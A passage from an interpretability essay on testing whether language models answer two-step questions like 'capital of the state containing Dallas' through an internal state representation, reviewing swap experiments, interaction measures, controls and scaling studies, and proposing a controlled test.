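| Readable but unused state | C → S, but C and R → Y | Austin |
| Parallel routes | C → S, then S, C and R → Y | Depends on the stronger route |

Models contain readable but unused features, as in the earlier cases of ANDs and XORs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with two transcoder latents for "green". They have similar descriptions, and both are active when a user asks for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing. The second latent matters for colour codes. When the user asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

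Descriptions of similar-looking latents are a poor guide to which one affects a model's answer. Anthropic researchers collected ten groups of such latents, each containing one that affected the answer, and asked a language model to identify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the language model scored 0.46 when it saw only the text that activates each latent, and 0.36 when it also saw which tokens and later latents each one promotes.

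### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used an attribution graph to trace how Haiku answers the Dallas prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which combine with "say a capital" latents to activate "say Austin". The paper also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps.

The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by inhibiting one group of latents at a time, setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the latents for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. These results suggest that Haiku computes "Texas" and "say a capital" separately before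 combining them.

They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the latents that represent California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the most informative result of the set because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento", and the answer would have stayed "Austin" if the model represented the state without using it.

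Lindsey and colleagues give no success rate for such swaps over a larger set of prompts. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the effects on other latents are guaranteed by the intervention itself, because it holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

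### The same steps in neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for these steps in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the most likely next tokens. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups of two neurons for Dallas, two for Texas and four for "say a capital".

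They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals, as suppressing the Dallas latents had done in Haiku. Steering the sixth group, six neurons for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had passed the same threshold.

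Only one neuron, from the "say a capital" group, was tested on all 50 questions. Changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on a majority of them. The questions never name the state, so the model must have inferred it. But this doesn't show that the model used the state to find the capital. A model that represented Texas and separately recalled "Austin" from "Dallas" could make the same switch once it became less inclined to name a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons tests more directly whether the answer depends on the state, but that result is reported for only one question.

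### What each intervention rules out

The main interventions provide evidence against different rivals:

| Intervention | Result expected from two steps | Rival it counts against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the state | "Austin" becomes less likely | Unused state | General damage has the same effect |
| Steer towards California | "Sacramento" becomes more likely | Unused state | The direction may promote "Sacramento" directly |
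| Patch in the state from the Oakland prompt | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | Unused state, and a shortcut that works alone | The patch may contain the answer |
| Repeat the swap on unseen states | The answers follow the new states | An intervention tuned to a few examples | A weaker shortcut may still exist |

Patching a residual stream vector from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt could give the expected answer even if the model never used a representation of California, because by a late layer the vector may already represent "Sacramento". A researcher can check this by copying the same vector into a prompt about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The answer should become "Los Angeles" if the vector represents California, but "Sacramento" if it represents the finished answer. A researcher can also patch a vector from a prompt about Houston into the original Dallas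 prompt, which should leave the answer as "Austin" because Houston is also in Texas.

To measure a shortcut that works alongside the two steps, a researcher can change the city and the internal state separately. Let $y$ be the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". With invented numbers, the results might be:

| City in the prompt | State inside the model | y |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 6 |
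| Dallas | California | −3 |
| Oakland | Texas | 3 |
| Oakland | California | −6 |

Changing only the state lowers $y$ by 9, and changing only the city lowers it by 3. The route through the state therefore accounts for three quarters of the total change of 12, and the shortcut for the rest. A test that recorded only the top answer would miss the shortcut, because the second row already gives "Sacramento".

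### Measuring an interaction

For a join, a researcher can also switch the two inputs on and off in all four combinations and calculate

$$I = y(A,B) - y(A,0) - y(0,B) + y(0,0).$$

The interaction $I$ is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. Here $y$ is the score of "Austin" in four invented cases:

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
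| A and B each add to the score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A later unit responds to A and B together | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −8 |
| The answer depends on B, which A normally produces | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first case shows that a model can use both inputs without an interaction. "Texas" might raise the scores of all Texan cities and "capital" the scores of all capitals, so "Austin" would win because it gets both increases. The last case is a perfect chain, but its interaction is zero because the answer depends only on $B$ once the researcher controls both values. The measure therefore can't test whether a model reasons in a chain.

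A nonzero interaction isn't enough to establish a join either. In the third case, the interaction is large but negative because the inputs are backups for each other. The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the same output. Suppose that the log-odds of "Austin" are −5 with neither input, −2 with either one alone and 1 with both. The effects add up, so the interaction in log-odds is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.73, which give an interaction of 0.50.

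Transformers can also create interactions between unrelated features because they rescale the residual stream before each layer. Adding a long vector for one feature shrinks every other feature's contribution after rescaling, and an interaction measure would detect this.

### When two steering vectors produce a third behaviour

Hewitt (2026) gives an extreme example in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using gradient descent to learn two steering vectors that each produce their own behaviour in a language model. Adding both vectors at once selectively produces a third, unrelated behaviour. If $y$ measures the third behaviour, the interaction is strongly positive, but this does not show that the model normally computes that behaviour from the other two.

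In a second experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction that produces four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, at four strengths. Both results conflict with the common assumptions that adding directions combines their meanings and that a longer vector just means more of the same feature.

One objection is that vectors found by this kind of search are unnatural, and that real features may still add up as expected. Hewitt replies that there is no better reason to call SAE latents or differences between average activations natural. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and vectors learned by gradient descent steer models better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and unnatural vectors should define it precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt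 accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

For the Dallas test, I think it matters less whether a vector is natural than whether researchers fitted it to the result.

 

Hewitt trained the vectors so that their sum would have the unrelated effect. Lindsey and colleagues took the California latents from a different prompt and did not train them to produce "Sacramento". But they had to choose how strongly to activate the latents, and some of their other swaps needed larger values. That choice needs care, because Hewitt's second experiment shows that strength alone can change what a direction does.

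A change in behaviour also doesn't identify the feature that caused it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked whether steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT contained the SAE latents for the same concepts. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The mismatch could be due to the latents as well as the vectors, because SAE dictionaries vary a lot between training runs.

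### Controls

A successful swap should work better than a random change of the same size. This is a demanding control, because in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points did as well at editing facts as fully trained ones. It is also useful to swap in a similar-looking latent that, according to the causal graph, should have no effect.

Backup routes create the opposite problem, making a feature that the model uses look unused. If two sets of neurons each represent Texas and either is enough, ablating only one changes nothing. In the third case of the interaction table, ablating A or B alone leaves the score at 9, and only ablating both lowers it to 1. When ablating one group, such as the "state" neurons in Llama, has no effect, researchers therefore need to ablate it together with other candidates.

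An untrained copy of the model is a control for the method used to find the state. This control matters most for causal abstraction, a formal version of the swap test. The researcher writes an algorithm with a variable for the state and chooses a mapping between that variable and the model's activations. The researcher then changes the variable in the algorithm and the activations mapped to it in the model, and checks how often the two outputs agree.

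If the mapping can be any reversible function, the test can succeed on almost any model. Suppose a model is a lookup table from cities to capitals, with no representation of states. Each city still produces a different activation vector, so a flexible mapping can assign the label "Texas" to the vector for Dallas. When the researcher changes the label to "California", the inverse mapping can produce the vector for Oakland. The model then outputs "Sacramento", which counts as evidence of a state variable even though only the mapping links cities to states.

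In 2025, Sutter and colleagues generalised this result by proving that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also found mappings under which randomly initialised language models agreed perfectly with an algorithm for the "John and Mary" task described earlier, even though the models could not perform the task. Restricting the mapping to a few linear directions makes the test harder to pass by accident, but assumes that the model stores the state linearly. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model and testing the mapping on unseen states helps show how much of the agreement comes from the mapping.

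### Six grades of evidence

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The table applies them to the state in the Dallas example:

| Level | What it requires | Evidence for the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations | Good: "Texas" units are active although the prompt doesn't name Texas |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Not measured across cities |
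| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's actual direction | Not shown |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Not shown, since the graph's error terms guarantee a match |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature alters behaviour through the claimed route | Good, for a few prompts |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Partial: the swap to "Sacramento" succeeded, but without a success rate |

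Evidence can meet a higher level without meeting every lower one. The Dallas example has good evidence at level 5 but hasn't reached level 3, which is possible because an intervention can change the state without isolating its exact direction. Level 6 matters most for the two-step claim. It requires many swaps whose results the researcher predicted in advance.

### Does hidden reasoning improve with size?

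In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for two-step reasoning in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models showed stronger evidence of recalling the intermediate fact, but no stronger evidence of using it for the second step. Later results vary with the kind of facts and how the models learned them.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend and an enemy, so a two-step question could ask for the birthday of someone's friend. For people who had never appeared in combined facts during pretraining, size made no difference:

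| Parameters | One-step accuracy | Two-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

Adding combined facts to the pretraining data raised two-step accuracy to as much as 76%, but only for people who appeared in those facts. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable method. They argue that making the models larger would not help, but their largest model is small by current standards.

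*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a mechanism for similar failures. When the second step differed from the training data, the lower layers still computed the intermediate entity, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn it into an output instead of reasoning from it. Because the entity was readable but not used for the second step, a probe alone would have made the model appear to reason in two steps.

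Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to recall them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters answered one-step questions almost perfectly but scored within five percentage points of chance on this task, even after training on a trillion tokens. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Even 50% is weak evidence that a model combines two steps, because it could reach that score by ruling out one year and guessing between the other two.

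Commercial models do much better. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested them on questions they had to answer immediately, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The dataset combines unrelated facts to make memorisation unlikely, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

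| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two newer models got their scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. This addition raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. A comparison between models therefore has to use prompts of the same length.

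These results make pure memorisation an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that size caused the improvement. The models differ in training data and methods, and Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. This could make the model's scores too low, though there is a small chance they are too high because some reasoning went unreported. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without written steps to how well the base model predicts text. Larger models usually predict text better, so this suggests that size helps indirectly.

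### Why larger models are harder to test

A larger model stores more rare facts, so it is more likely to have memorised the answer to a question that a small model would have to work out. Dallas and Austin are a poor test pair because they often appear together in text. Rarer pairs reduce the problem, but a small model may not have learned the separate facts. If it fails the two-step question because it hasn't learned which state a town is in, the failure is not evidence about its ability to combine facts.

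Larger models also have more places for backup routes. In the Pythia models discussed earlier, larger models needed more components to recover the same share of performance, so ablating a fixed number of units could have less effect even if the model reasoned the same way. A larger model also has more layers and units to search, and with enough combinations of layer, direction and strength, a few will seem to work by chance.

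The steps may not appear in order. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, described parallel processes in models answering multi-step questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that knowledge needed for a later step can appear at the last token in shallow layers and influence the choice of answer. A researcher who expects Texas to appear first and Austin several layers later could misread such a model. That work used relatively small models, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds at 70 billion parameters.

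### A test across one model family

Allen-Zhu's transformers would suit a controlled comparison. Checkpoints are public at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and models of all three sizes trained on a trillion tokens of the same data. That data comes from a public corpus, so a researcher could search it for passages that mention a city together with its state capital. The test could run as follows:

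1. Write down the causal graph and the predicted answer to every swap before looking inside the models.
2. Choose several non-capital cities per state. At each size, keep the questions for which the model knows both the city's state and the state's capital. Analyse the questions that all three models pass separately, so that the comparison includes a common set.
3. Divide the 50 states into two halves. Use 25 to find where each model represents the state, with the same small number of linear directions at every size. Fix the layer, token position and strength.
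4. Swap states among the other 25, which gives 600 ordered pairs. Record how often the answer becomes the new state's capital, and how far the scores move when it doesn't.
5. Repeat the swaps with a different request, such as the state's largest city, to check that the patch doesn't contain the finished answer.
6. Change the city while holding the internal state fixed, to measure the shortcut.
7. Run the same procedure with random directions of equal length, with two cities from the same state, and on an untrained copy of each model. Where ablating one group has no effect, ablate it together with other groups that represent the state.

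The 600 pairs share only 25 states, so they provide less evidence than 600 independent cases would, and the error bars should reflect that. The results should also include how many questions each model passed in the second step, because a swap rate of 80% means little if it covers only the few best-known cities.

If swaps succeed more often in the larger models and the effect of the city shrinks, the larger models rely more on the two-step route. If both effects grow, the routes probably work in parallel. If two-step accuracy rises while swaps succeed less often, the larger models may be using memorised answers or may represent the state in a way that a few linear directions can't capture. Repeating the third step with more directions, adding the same number for the untrained copies, would help separate those two explanations.
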